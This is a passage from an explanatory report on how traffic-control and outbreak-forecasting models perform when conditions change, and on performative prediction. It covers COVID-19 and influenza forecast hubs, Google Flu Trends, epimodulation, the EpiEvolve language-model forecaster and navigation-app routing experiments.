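|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (different mix) | 79 | 97 | 85 |
| 2 (different mix) | 85 | 96 | 83 |
| 3 (different mix) | 96 | 101 | 106 |
| 4 (heavier traffic) | 110 | 116 | 124 |
| 5 (heavier traffic) | 147 | 153 | 245 |

Travel times were up to 22% longer with MetaLight than with the specially trained controller, and up to 66% longer with the unadapted controller. According to the text, the unadapted controller was trained for scenario 1, but its results suggest it was trained for scenario 2, where it had the shortest travel time of all.

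A repeat of the test used traffic counts from a junction in Orem, Utah. A controller trained on the morning peak took 102 seconds in the afternoon peak, when volume was 60% higher, while one trained for the afternoon took 87. But unfamiliar traffic doesn't always make a controller perform worse. In another experiment, a controller trained on midday traffic took 85 seconds in the afternoon peak, compared with 89 for the one trained for the afternoon.

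Chance may account for some of the differences in these Utah results. In the two lighter periods, the specially trained controllers' times differed by 11 to 20 seconds between the two experiments, even though both based their traffic on the same counts. That variation could explain the 18-second gap behind the 22% figure, but the 98-second gap behind the 66% figure is much harder to attribute to chance.

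### From simulation to the street

Simulations can repeat the same crash with and without a new controller, which no city can do on its streets. In *Spatiotemporal Forecasting of Incidents and Congestion with Implications for Sustainable Traffic Control*, Kinchen, Bai and colleagues (2025) ran matching simulations of New York's Broadway corridor with and without collisions. They report accurate forecasts from a network that includes DCRNN, but the network was trained and tested on crashes from the same simulator. Real drivers slow down to look, turn around or block a junction in ways that a simulator may leave out, so moving the model to Broadway would itself be a distribution shift.

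Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, trained graph networks to predict how queues would respond to each possible sequence of green lights. Their controller tries out sequences on this model, applies the first step of the best one it finds and then plans again. In simulations of a regular grid and a more varied network of 21 junctions, it had a lower average travel time in every crash scenario than fixed timing, five reinforcement-learning controllers and MaxPressure, a rule that sets the lights from current queues.

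The learned forecasts seem to have contributed to this result. When the researchers replaced them with a standard calibrated traffic model and kept the rest of the controller the same, travel times rose by 31 to 34%. The controller's advantage over a version of MaxPressure with the same measurements was 13%.

The controller received the location of each crash and the number of lanes it blocked as soon as the crash happened. It also received an immediate signal when the road cleared, but no advance information about how long the blockage would last. With this information as an input, a crash is closer to covariate shift. On a real street, the control room may not learn of a crash until someone phones or an operator notices it on a camera.

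Even a short delay can let a long queue form. If 900 vehicles an hour approach a blocked lane and only 300 get past, the queue grows by ten vehicles a minute. After five minutes it contains 50 vehicles and, at seven metres each, is 350 metres long. Nguyen and colleagues point out that detectors near the stop line often miss the far end of such queues, so the controller would underestimate the queue's length just as it began to respond.

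Planning with a learned model may well keep its advantage on real streets, but the 13% figure is a poor estimate of how large that advantage would be. A city would get a better estimate by running the same simulations with the reporting delays from its own crash records before connecting the controller to real lights. It could also limit what the controller decides. Taschin and colleagues describe a design that chooses only how long each green light lasts, which makes it more robust to unfamiliar traffic but somewhat less flexible.

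## What happens to outbreak forecasts when conditions change?

Outbreak forecasts can fail because the epidemic has changed or because the way it is measured has changed. A new variant or a change in the population's immunity alters how fast a disease spreads. Changes in testing, reporting or search habits alter the figures a model receives, even if the number of infections stays the same. These effects can look alike on a chart of weekly cases, so epidemiologists may need other data, such as genetic sequences or wastewater samples, to tell them apart.

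### New variants and unusual influenza seasons

The Omicron variant led to some of the worst forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic. When it arrived in late 2021, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub was collecting forecasts for every state and county. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined the last case forecasts that the CDC published, in December 2021. In most places, reported cases fell outside the 95% intervals of the Hub's ensemble at every horizon from one to four weeks. The models' training data contained no variant that had spread so fast.

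Genetic sequencing can reveal a new variant before it dominates, but only after a delay. In the US SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub, teams estimate each variant's share of infections by state, from 31 days before the submission date to 10 days after it. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) reports that sequences from the latest week or two are rarely available by the submission date. In the hub's first season, from October 2024 to June 2025, a baseline that pooled sequences from the whole country did well, and most of the five other models did about the same or slightly worse. Models built for a single place did better than those that covered every state, possibly because their developers had more local data and received it sooner. The hub covers only variants already in circulation, so its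 estimates can't predict the emergence of new ones.

Influenza's dominant subtype also varies from year to year. In 2025–26, H3N2 made up 87% of the influenza A sequences the CDC reported, according to *What proportions of influenza A subtype sequences will CDC report*, a question on Metaculus, where people submit probability forecasts. In November, the site's forecasters had expected 83%. Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26* (2025) reports that they slightly raised their estimates of a severe season because of mutations found in H3N2. A model trained only on past admissions cannot account for such news. Pandemic strains can disrupt the usual pattern even more. AMJ's *Infectious Disease Forecastability and Forecasts* describes research that found the seasons around the 2009 H1N1 pandemic were less predictable than their size would suggest.

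### Changes in immunity

Immunity builds up during a wave as people recover, and declines afterwards as protection fades or the virus evolves to evade it. In the SIR example, infections stop growing when 63% of the city's residents are still susceptible. Suppose a variant then evades some people's immunity and raises that share to 75%. With the same transmission rate, infections would start growing by almost 40% a week, and the earlier case counts would have contained no sign of this change.

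BA.5, an Omicron subvariant that spread in the United States in mid-2022, evaded antibodies better than its predecessors. In *EpiEvolve*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model trained on data up to May 2021 predicted the trend in each state's COVID-19 hospital admissions. It was right 64% of the time while the earlier subvariant BA.2 dominated, but only 43% under BA.5. Behaviour and testing also changed over that period, so BA.5's evasion of antibodies may explain only part of the drop.

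### Changes in testing and reporting

Suppose a city has 10,000 infections a week and 40% of them lead to a reported positive test, which gives 4,000 reported cases. Infections then rise to 15,000 a week while the reported share falls to 25%, perhaps because more people test at home. The city now records 3,750 cases. Reported cases have fallen by about 6% even though infections have risen by half, so a model that extends the trend in reported cases will forecast a further decline.

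Germany and Poland changed their testing strategies and restrictions during a steep wave in late 2020. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* evaluated forecasts from 13 teams in those months. The forecast intervals were generally too narrow, and the case forecasts beat a simple baseline only at short horizons. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found better results from January to April 2021, when most models beat a baseline that repeats the last observed value for most targets. The researchers attribute the earlier difficulty to rapidly changing restrictions, but it is unclear how much of the error came from changes in testing.

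Data that a model depends on can also disappear. During the pandemic, technology companies published estimates of how much people moved around, and 7 of the 26 case models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated used mobility data. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (Gibson, Fox and colleagues, 2025) notes that many potential inputs, including mobility and mask-wearing estimates, ended in early 2022. A team that relied on them had to find a substitute or retrain its model without them.

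As testing declined, forecasters made more use of wastewater, which contains virus from people who never take a test. Wastewater monitoring has also changed, with the national network growing from 209 sampling sites in September 2020 to more than 1,500 by December 2022, according to *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (Alhassan, Karami and colleagues, 2025). How virus levels in wastewater relate to clinical data may also depend on the dominant variant and on testing habits. The researchers therefore fitted each of their 11 models to only the latest ten weeks of data, partly to limit the influence of outdated conditions. ARIMA and a model that fits a smooth curve did best one to two weeks ahead in most regions. At three to four weeks, ensembles of models that treat an epidemic as several overlapping waves did best.

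US federal reporting has been interrupted twice recently. Mandatory hospital reporting paused for six months in 2024, mostly outside the influenza season, so the pause may have had little effect on winter forecasts. The government shutdown in autumn 2025 interrupted the CDC's respiratory data, leaving forecasters with less information just as the influenza season was beginning. When the data returned, the epidemiologist Caitlin Rivers wrote in *Regional editions resuming* that there were signs influenza might be worse than usual that season.

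Hospital reporting was also incomplete later that winter. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) warns that this could affect the forecasts but doesn't measure the effect. Researchers could estimate the effect by comparing forecast errors, relative to a baseline, between states with complete and incomplete reporting in the same weeks.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, is the best-known example of a disease model that failed because its data changed. It estimated the percentage of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The CDC published the same percentage one to two weeks later, so Google's estimate was a nowcast.

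Ginsberg and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in 2009. They took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and tested how well each one alone tracked the CDC's figures for nine regions between 2003 and 2007. They then combined the 45 best queries into a single share of all searches, Q, and fitted the following equation, where P is the share of doctor visits:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(Q) + ε

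The logit of a share p is ln(p / (1 − p)), β₀ and β₁ are fitted numbers, and ε is the error. On data from 2007–08 not used for fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. Correlation measures only whether two series rise and fall together, so an estimate that is always twice the true value has a perfect correlation with it.

Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic in spring 2009, and Google revised the model that autumn. The revised model then began to overestimate flu levels. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, its estimate was about twice the CDC's figure. Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that the model's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

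There are several explanations, and more than one may be correct.

- **Chance matches.** Google had 50 million candidate queries but only 1,152 data points, so many queries could match the CDC's figures by coincidence. Searches about high-school basketball did, because the basketball season is also in winter. Google removed them by hand, but less obvious cases may have remained.
- **News coverage.** Google attributed the 2012–13 error to heavy media coverage of influenza, which led healthy people to search for it.
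- **Changes to the search engine.** Lazer and colleagues pointed out that Google had started suggesting related searches and listing possible diagnoses for symptoms. Both could increase the number of influenza searches without any increase in illness.

Outsiders couldn't settle the question because Google never published the 45 queries. News coverage and changes to the search engine would both be concept drift, since either would mean that the same amount of illness produced more searches.

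Google changed the Google Flu Trends model in 2013 to reduce the effect of news coverage and added CDC data in 2014. In August 2015, it stopped publishing estimates and began giving its search data to the CDC and academic groups. Lazer and colleagues' results support adding CDC data. A simple model that used only past CDC figures had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches contained useful information.

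### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub at turning points

Lopez and colleagues evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases from July 2020 to December 2021. For states and territories, 7 of 22 sets of team forecasts did better on average than a baseline that repeated the last observed value, and 11 did for the country as a whole. The hub's ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, did at least as well as the baseline in every state.

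These averages obscure failures when officials most needed a warning. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week-ahead intervals contained the outcome in fewer than half of the states and territories. The ensemble also failed to predict a large fall in national cases in January 2021, when only its one-week-ahead interval contained the outcome.

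The weighted interval score (WIS) rises with the number of cases, so Lopez and colleagues adjusted for case counts when they compared phases of the pandemic. They also classified each week in each state by the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects. Forecasts were generally worst when cases were rising or falling rapidly. After repeated periods of low coverage, the CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021.

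Forecasts of deaths were more dependable than forecasts of cases. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, examined 28 models over 79 weeks and found that the ensemble was more accurate than any model that contributed to it. Deaths follow infections by several weeks, so a rise in cases gives advance warning, and 24 of the 28 models used case data. Over both periods in the German and Polish studies, the ensemble's death forecasts were satisfactorily reliable, but its case forecasts did no better than the baseline three and four weeks ahead.

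Death forecasts still got worse when the trend changed. Mathis and colleagues note in their evaluation of FluSight that these forecasts were systematically too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling. Influenza forecasts had similar trouble in the winter of 2022–23. Between October and January, when admissions rose steeply and peaked, only one model's 95% intervals contained the outcome more than 80% of the time. That model, LUCompUncertLab-humanjudgment, appears from its name to have relied on people's judgement.

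Cities can expect somewhat worse forecasts than states. Most teams' case forecasts had a smaller advantage over the baseline in small counties than in large ones, although the ensemble's advantage was about the same at every scale. AMJ describes research in which COVID-19 and influenza admissions were also easier to forecast in larger populations.

### The 2024–25 and 2025–26 seasons

Some influenza models have improved since those early seasons. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* describes Influpaint, which adapts a technique from image generators to fill in the missing weeks of an influenza season. In 2022–23, it ranked 9th of 17 systems, and its 50% intervals contained the outcome only 36% of the time. It was among the top models in 2024–25, but its developers had improved the algorithm and the training data by then, so the better ranking doesn't necessarily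 mean it forecasts better when conditions change.

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that teams that had taken part for more years tended to be more accurate, which fits Influpaint's record. The longer record also supports using ensembles, since the CDC's ensemble ranked among the top forecasts every year.

In August 2025, CDC experts issued an outlook for the whole 2025–26 winter. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the overall peak was within the expected range but the individual diseases did not behave as expected. A forecast of the total can be right even when its parts are wrong, because one disease may be worse than expected and another milder. That may be good enough for planning hospital beds, but not for deciding how much influenza medicine to order. The evaluation is not evidence about the accuracy of weekly forecasts,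 but the CDC's weekly influenza forecasts also became less accurate that season when influenza activity changed rapidly.

### Why forecasts overshoot peaks

Forecasts that extend recent growth will overshoot when growth slows. In this example, hospital admissions rose from 100 in week 1 to 140 in week 2. Two methods forecast admissions one week ahead. One assumes that the latest weekly percentage change will continue, and the other repeats the last value.

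| Week | Actual admissions | Latest growth continues | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 182 | 196 | 140 |
| 4 | 210 | 237 | 182 |
| 5 (peak) | 215 | 242 | 210 |
| 6 | 190 | 220 | 215 |
| 7 | 150 | 168 | 190 |

The growth method forecasts too high every week because growth keeps slowing. The last-value baseline is too low until the peak and too high afterwards, as the COVID-19 death forecasts were. The growth method's error also increases quickly the further ahead it forecasts. In week 3, it forecasts 520 admissions for week 7, but the actual number is 150.

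According to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, the ensemble forecasts made between 2020 and 2022 tended to predict much larger peaks than occurred and to underestimate the start of waves. The four-week forecasts shown for autumn 2022 had intervals wide enough to include the actual peaks, so a hospital that planned for the whole range would have been prepared but would have kept more beds free than it needed.

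Outbreaks slow partly because fewer people remain susceptible, which simple statistical models such as ARIMA don't account for. Transmission models include this effect, but they don't always forecast peaks better. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* compares a transmission model with an autoregressive one, which forecasts from recent values much as ARIMA does. Neither predicted the turning point well, and the autoregressive model had lower errors around the peak. The transmission model's forecasts held the transmission rate at its latest estimate, so they could not predict a peak caused by people reducing their contacts.

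### Epimodulation

Gibson and colleagues developed a correction called epimodulation, which bends a forecast downwards as the expected number of infections adds up. For a forecast k steps ahead, it is

ỹ(t+k) = ŷ(t+k) · exp(−θ · Σŷ)

Here ŷ is the original forecast, ỹ is the corrected one, and Σŷ is the sum of the original forecasts up to that step. The number θ sets how quickly susceptible people run out. The exponential term comes from the SIR model, in which the share of people who have escaped infection falls exponentially as infections accumulate. If θ is 0, the term equals 1 and the corrected forecast equals the original.

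The next table shows the growth method's forecasts from week 3 after the correction, with θ = 0.0008, a value chosen to suit this example.

| Week | Original forecast | Corrected forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 237 | 196 | 210 |
| 5 | 308 | 199 | 215 |
| 6 | 400 | 188 | 190 |
| 7 | 520 | 161 | 150 |

In practice, forecasters have to estimate θ, which they do by recreating earlier forecasts and choosing the value that would have minimised the squared error. In Gibson and colleagues' simulation, the estimate stayed at 0 until the first wave began to slow, so the method does not help early in the first wave of a new disease.

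The researchers tested epimodulation on past US hospital admissions with three simple statistical models. Two of these were Holt-Winters, which extends a smoothed level and trend, and a spline model, which fits a smooth curve. The table shows how much epimodulation reduced mean absolute error.

| Disease | Model | All forecasts | Peak period | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
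| COVID-19 | ARIMA | 10.0% | 19.0% | 3.9% | 12.3% |
| COVID-19 | Holt-Winters | 12.5% | 23.3% | 5.7% | 15.2% |
| COVID-19 | Spline | 8.2% | 19.8% | −2.0% | 11.3% |
| Influenza | ARIMA | 17.6% | 23.9% | 7.7% | 20.9% |
| Influenza | Holt-Winters | 17.7% | 24.4% | 9.6% | 21.2% |
| Influenza | Spline | 23.2% | 28.2% | 16.0% | 26.5% |

The average reduction was about 10% for COVID-19 and 20% for influenza. In the peak periods, it was 21% for COVID-19 and 26% for influenza. The COVID-19 peak period was January and February 2022, during the first Omicron wave. The influenza peak period ran from November 2022 to the start of March 2023, which is most of a season. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble was a stronger starting point, and it improved by 5.2% overall and 10% before and during peaks.

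UT Austin's *A New Tool for Healthcare Gives Better Outbreak Forecasts* reports a much larger improvement of up to 55% during peaks. The announcement covers hospital admission forecasts for influenza and COVID-19 but does not name the model or disease behind that figure. The largest improvement in the August 2025 version of the paper is 28%. The 55% may come from additional tests in the later journal version, and because it is a maximum, it is a poor guide to the improvement a health department should expect.

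The live results are weaker. In FluSight in the first half of 2022, the team's uncorrected spline model had a WIS 35% worse than the naive baseline's. An early version of epimodulation, without the current method of estimating θ, beat the naive baseline by 5% for influenza the following season and by 21% for COVID-19, but was still well behind the hubs' ensembles. The two influenza results come from different seasons, so the correction may not account for all of the improvement.

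Epimodulation can only lower a forecast of admissions, because the exponential term is never greater than 1. It therefore can't correct forecasts that show too little growth early in an outbreak, an error Lyu and colleagues found in every model in SpatialEpiBench. After a variant such as BA.5 has made many people susceptible again, a θ learned from earlier waves might also lower the forecasts too soon. Gibson and colleagues found no region or period in which the correction made forecasts worse overall, but its benefit for COVID-19 declined over the three years of the test.

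### EpiEvolve

EpiEvolve, which Lu and colleagues published in June 2026, is designed to adapt to new conditions by learning from its past errors. The system uses a language model trained on COVID-19 data through May 2021. Each week, it predicts whether hospital admissions in each US state will fall substantially, fall moderately, remain stable, rise moderately or rise substantially. Its inputs include recent admissions, vaccination rates, government policies and descriptions of the circulating variants.

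The language model doesn't change after its initial training. Once the outcome of a forecast is known, the system stores the forecast with its outcome and a one-sentence lesson. It turns recurring lessons into rules every four weeks, and also when a new variant becomes dominant or errors rise far above their earlier level. For each new forecast, the system adds eight similar past cases and any matching rules to the model's prompt, favoring cases from the current variant's period.

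In the week of 13 June 2022, for example, the unaided model predicted stable admissions in Florida, while EpiEvolve correctly predicted a moderate increase. EpiEvolve had retrieved a case from neighbouring Georgia, where admissions had started to rise under BA.5. It had also found a rule that admissions tend to rise when a new variant emerges after a stable period and fewer than 75% of people have had a vaccine.

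Lu and colleagues tested the system on 4,050 forecasts, one for each state in each of 81 weeks from June 2021 to December 2022. The table shows the percentage of forecasts that were correct while each variant was dominant.

| Method | Delta | BA.1 | BA.2 | BA.5 | BQ.1 | All weeks | Recovery lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 Forecast Hub ensemble | 39.3 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 13.9 | 16.5 | 32.5 | not given |
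| Language model, no updates | 58.7 | 71.3 | 64.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 56.1 | 5 weeks |
| Same model, retrained periodically | 58.7 | 70.0 | 62.5 | 46.0 | 49.0 | 56.6 | 5 weeks |
| Claude, with examples in its prompt | 56.3 | 62.4 | 56.1 | 47.9 | 44.7 | 55.7 | 5 weeks |
| EpiEvolve | 62.4 | 75.1 | 68.7 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 62.9 | 2 weeks |

EpiEvolve was 63% accurate and made about 275 more correct forecasts than the same language model did without updates. Most of the improvement came with BA.5 and BQ.1, the variants furthest from the training data. Periodic retraining helped much less.

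The recovery lag is the number of weeks after a change of variant before a method's accuracy reaches its own later average under the new variant. EpiEvolve's accuracy fell from 69% under BA.2 to 56% under BA.5, so a two-week lag means that it reached the lower level within two weeks, not that it regained its previous accuracy.

The comparison with the Forecast Hub is weak evidence that EpiEvolve is better than conventional forecasts. The hub's teams forecast numbers of admissions, and Lu and colleagues converted those forecasts into the five categories. The ensemble's accuracy under BA.5 was 14%, below the 20% expected from random guessing, so the conversion may have put it at a disadvantage. Always answering "stable" would have been right 29% of the time over the whole test. The study also lacks a baseline that repeats each state's latest known trend. Such a baseline might do well, because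 the categories depend on smoothed data and probably often stay the same from week to week.

The test replayed past data, and the system received each week's results only after making that week's forecasts. In live use, the results would arrive later and backfill would change some of them. The researchers also designed the system knowing how the pandemic had developed. Its default settings were the most accurate of those they tried on these same 81 weeks, and the alternatives scored between 61% and 62.5%.

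Hindsight may also have come from the language model's training. EpiEvolve uses Qwen3, which was released in 2025, so the model's original training text could include accounts of the 2022 waves. That can't fully explain EpiEvolve's advantage, because the version without updates used the same model and did badly under BA.5. But the added cases and rules might have helped the model use information from its original training. A live trial during a new variant's spread would remove this doubt. It would also need to include the missing last-trend baseline.

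## What happens when people react to the forecast?

A forecast can cause a distribution shift. Drivers who read that a road will be congested may take another, and people who hear that influenza is about to surge may stay at home. Researchers call a prediction performative when people's reactions to it change the outcome it predicts.

People's reactions to a forecast can make it come true or prevent it from doing so. A forecast that pharmacies will run out of a medicine may cause a rush that empties their shelves, while a forecast of a traffic jam may prevent the jam by leading drivers to avoid the road. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such reactions made economic forecasting impossible. Three later scholars replied that a forecast can in principle account for the reaction and still come true, as *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) recounts.

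### Two roads into a city

Suppose 1,000 drivers enter a city each morning by road A or road B. Each road takes ten minutes when empty, plus two minutes for every 100 drivers on it. By habit, 700 drivers use A and 300 use B, so A takes 24 minutes and B takes 16. A navigation app forecasts that A will be eight minutes slower and advises drivers on A to switch.

| Share of A's drivers who switch | Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Average for all drivers |
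|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 700 | 300 | 24 | 16 | 21.6 |
| 10% | 630 | 370 | 22.6 | 17.4 | 20.7 |
| 29% | 500 | 500 | 20 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 50% | 350 | 650 | 17 | 23 | 20.9 |
| 57% | 300 | 700 | 16 | 24 | 21.6 |
| 80% | 140 | 860 | 12.8 | 27.2 | 25.2 |

Once more than 29% of A's drivers follow the app's advice, the forecast becomes self-defeating because B is then the slower road. The average driver still arrives sooner than without the app unless more than 57% follow the advice. A city that judged the app only by its accuracy would miss this benefit.

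### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put the problem in general terms. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. In their framework, the data come from D(θ), the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss, or penalty for error, on an observation Z, its average loss in use is

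PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if it is optimal for the data it produces:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

- ε limits how strongly the data react. If the parameters change by some distance, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε times that distance.
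- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.

These symbols are unrelated to the β and γ of the SIR model. Retraining converges if people's reaction to the forecast is weak enough compared with the curvature of the loss. If the reaction is stronger, retraining may never converge.

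The two roads show both cases. Let θ be the forecast gap between A and B in minutes, and suppose k drivers switch from A to B for each minute of that gap. Each switch makes A 0.02 minutes faster and B 0.02 minutes slower, so the actual gap is 8 − 0.04·k·θ. Each night, the app retrains on that day's actual gap and forecasts the same gap for the next day. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if ε = 0.04·k is below 1, which means fewer than 25 drivers switch per minute of forecast gap.

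| Drivers who switch per minute of forecast gap | ε | Forecast, day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| 30 | 1.2 | 8.0 | −1.6 | 9.9 | −3.9 | 12.7 |

If ten drivers switch roads for each minute of the announced gap, the forecast settles at 5.7 minutes, which matches the actual gap. But this accurate forecast doesn't produce the best traffic, because the average trip takes 20.8 minutes, compared with 20.0 when drivers divide equally between the roads. To move the 200 drivers needed for an equal split, the app would have to announce a false gap of 20 minutes.

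The theorem does not directly cover most neural networks, because their loss is not strongly convex in their weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this problem by treating the data as dependent on the network's predictions instead of its weights.

### Navigation advice on real and simulated streets

*New traffic apps may be pushing cars into residential areas* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reports that residents of Sherman Oaks blamed navigation apps for the traffic on a narrow, hilly street, where more than 150 cars passed in under an hour. The article gives no earlier count, so it is unclear how many of those cars the apps sent there.

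In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, varying only the share of drivers who used navigation apps. As adoption rose from 0 to 100%, the number of road segments that drivers used fell by up to 14%. Traffic moved towards highways and main roads, whose share of CO₂ emissions rose from 18% to 36% in Florence and from 10% to 26% in Milan.

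The complaints from Sherman Oaks could still be right, because a citywide shift towards main roads doesn't rule out extra traffic on particular side streets. The simulation also used routes for typical traffic, which leave out detours around a new jam. Its drivers without an app deviated at random from the fastest route, which may have put more of them on side streets than real habits do.

In heavy traffic, the environmental benefit usually stopped growing once 60 to 80% of drivers used a service. Four of the six services eventually raised emissions in Rome, by up to 9%, while Google Maps and TomTom's services cut them by 19 to 22% in Milan at full adoption. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), a Google simulation of Salt Lake City, found average savings of 6.5% in travel time and 1.7% in CO₂, but only for the vehicles that followed its routes. A service can help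 its users while leaving other drivers worse off, as happens in the two-road example when 80% switch.

In *Routing Around the Queue* (2026), simulated vehicles also switched back and forth between a direct road and a bypass until the researchers made each vehicle keep to a diversion once it had chosen one. Rerouting helped only in heavy traffic, when queues had lengthened the direct trip from 161 to 339 seconds. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) simulated two roads with a shared access road and found that live advice could fill the recommended road and make traffic denser on the access road too.

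The number of usable alternatives can limit how much people react to a forecast. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) simulated the Swiss village of Schattdorf, where rerouting 5% of vehicles every six minutes reduced nitrogen dioxide in residential streets. Raising the share to 10 or 15% had no further effect, because few of the additional vehicles had a faster route to switch to. This result comes from a single run for a village with several parallel roads.

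The best measured evidence comes from a Google experiment in ten US cities, which the company describes in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). Google chose about 100 congested road segments in each city. For six months, it alternated between days of normal routing and days when Google Maps steered drivers away from those segments if another route took about as long. This altered fewer than 2% of trips.

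Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen segments and by 0.35% on all affected segments, including those that received the diverted traffic. This small benefit fits the two-road example, in which moving the first few drivers helps. Some streets could still have become slower even though the average speed rose, and the company's account includes no separate result for residential streets.

### How a warning can prevent its own outbreak

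In the SIR example, infections grow by 20% a week, so a city with 100 weekly cases would have 207 four weeks later. Suppose the city publishes that forecast and people respond by cutting their contacts by 10%, which lowers the transmission rate β from 0.395 to 0.356. With 70% of residents susceptible, each infectious person then infects about 0.249 people a day, just under the recovery rate of 0.25, so infections stop growing. Four weeks later, the city records about 100 cases, and the forecast looks twice too high, even though it was right about what would have happened if people hadn't changed their behavior.

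In *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, Record and Pershing (2020) included people's reactions in an SIR epidemic model. When people responded quickly to the current number of infections, the peak was about 8% lower than with no response. When they responded to the forecast peak instead, it was about 12% lower. Forecasts that were too high reduced the peak further, and forecasts that were too low raised it. These percentages depend on parameters that Record and Pershing chose for illustration. People in the model also keep trusting a forecaster who always exaggerates, but real residents probably would not.

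People react to an epidemic as well as to forecasts of it. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus* fitted a model to June and July cases from an Ebola outbreak in Lofa County, Liberia, and projected them forward without any change in behaviour. Half of the simulations reached at least 13,411 reported cases by 1 November, far more than occurred. A version with gradually rising awareness fitted the full record well, so changed behaviour could explain the difference, but the researchers added rising awareness after seeing the outcome. The fit also does not show whether anyone in Lofa had heard a forecast.

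### Telling a changed public from a bad model

A forecaster could use this argument to excuse any overestimate. A Swedish team projected 96,000 COVID-19 deaths by 1 July 2020, but *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work* reports that 5,689 had been recorded by the end of that week. People in Sweden did change their behaviour that spring, but this alone doesn't show that behaviour accounts for a 17-fold error. Several checks can help to separate the effect of behaviour change from flaws in the forecast.

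Short-term forecasts leave little time for people's reactions to affect the outcome. Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, assume that COVID-19 patients enter hospital about nine days after infection. If so, a warning published today can hardly affect next week's admissions. If the one-week forecasts were also far too high, the public's reaction is unlikely to explain the error.

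If a warning leads people to reduce their contacts, that can explain why a forecast was too high, but not why one was too low. Public reaction can't explain the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's failure to predict steep rises unless the low forecasts reassured people enough to increase their contacts.

Forecasters can also publish conditional scenarios in advance, such as 207 cases if contacts stay the same and about 100 if they fall by 10%. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), the target is the outcome Y given a condition A. The forecast F no longer affects that target if

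P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

Here do(F) means that someone issues the forecast F. The equation holds if the forecast influences the outcome only through A. Each condition then has one correct forecast, and evaluators can score the scenario whose condition occurred. If the warning also makes people wear masks, the condition must cover mask-wearing as well as contacts.

Attributing a forecast's error to people's reactions requires evidence that their behaviour changed, preferably from a source other than case counts. *Accounting for behavioral responses during a flu epidemic using home television viewing* used viewing figures to estimate how much time people spent at home. Without the behavioural response, new cases in the model more than quadrupled by day 41. Evaluators can use such a measure to check the size and timing of a change as well as whether it happened. If halving the forecast error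 would require a 30% drop in contacts but contacts fell by only 5%, most of the error remains unexplained.

Traffic departments can run a more direct test by showing a forecast on some days and withholding it on others, as Google did with its routing. A health department could hardly withhold a warning of a dangerous outbreak for an experiment.

### Models that include behaviour

Some epidemic models forecast the reaction together with the disease. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SL-BiLEM*, present a model of that name, which starts from the SEIR model. This is an SIR model with an added group of people who have caught the disease but are not yet infectious. SL-BiLEM calculates the transmission rate on day t for a group of people g as

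β_eff(t, g) = β₀(g) · m_policy(t) · m_media(t) · m_comp(t, g)

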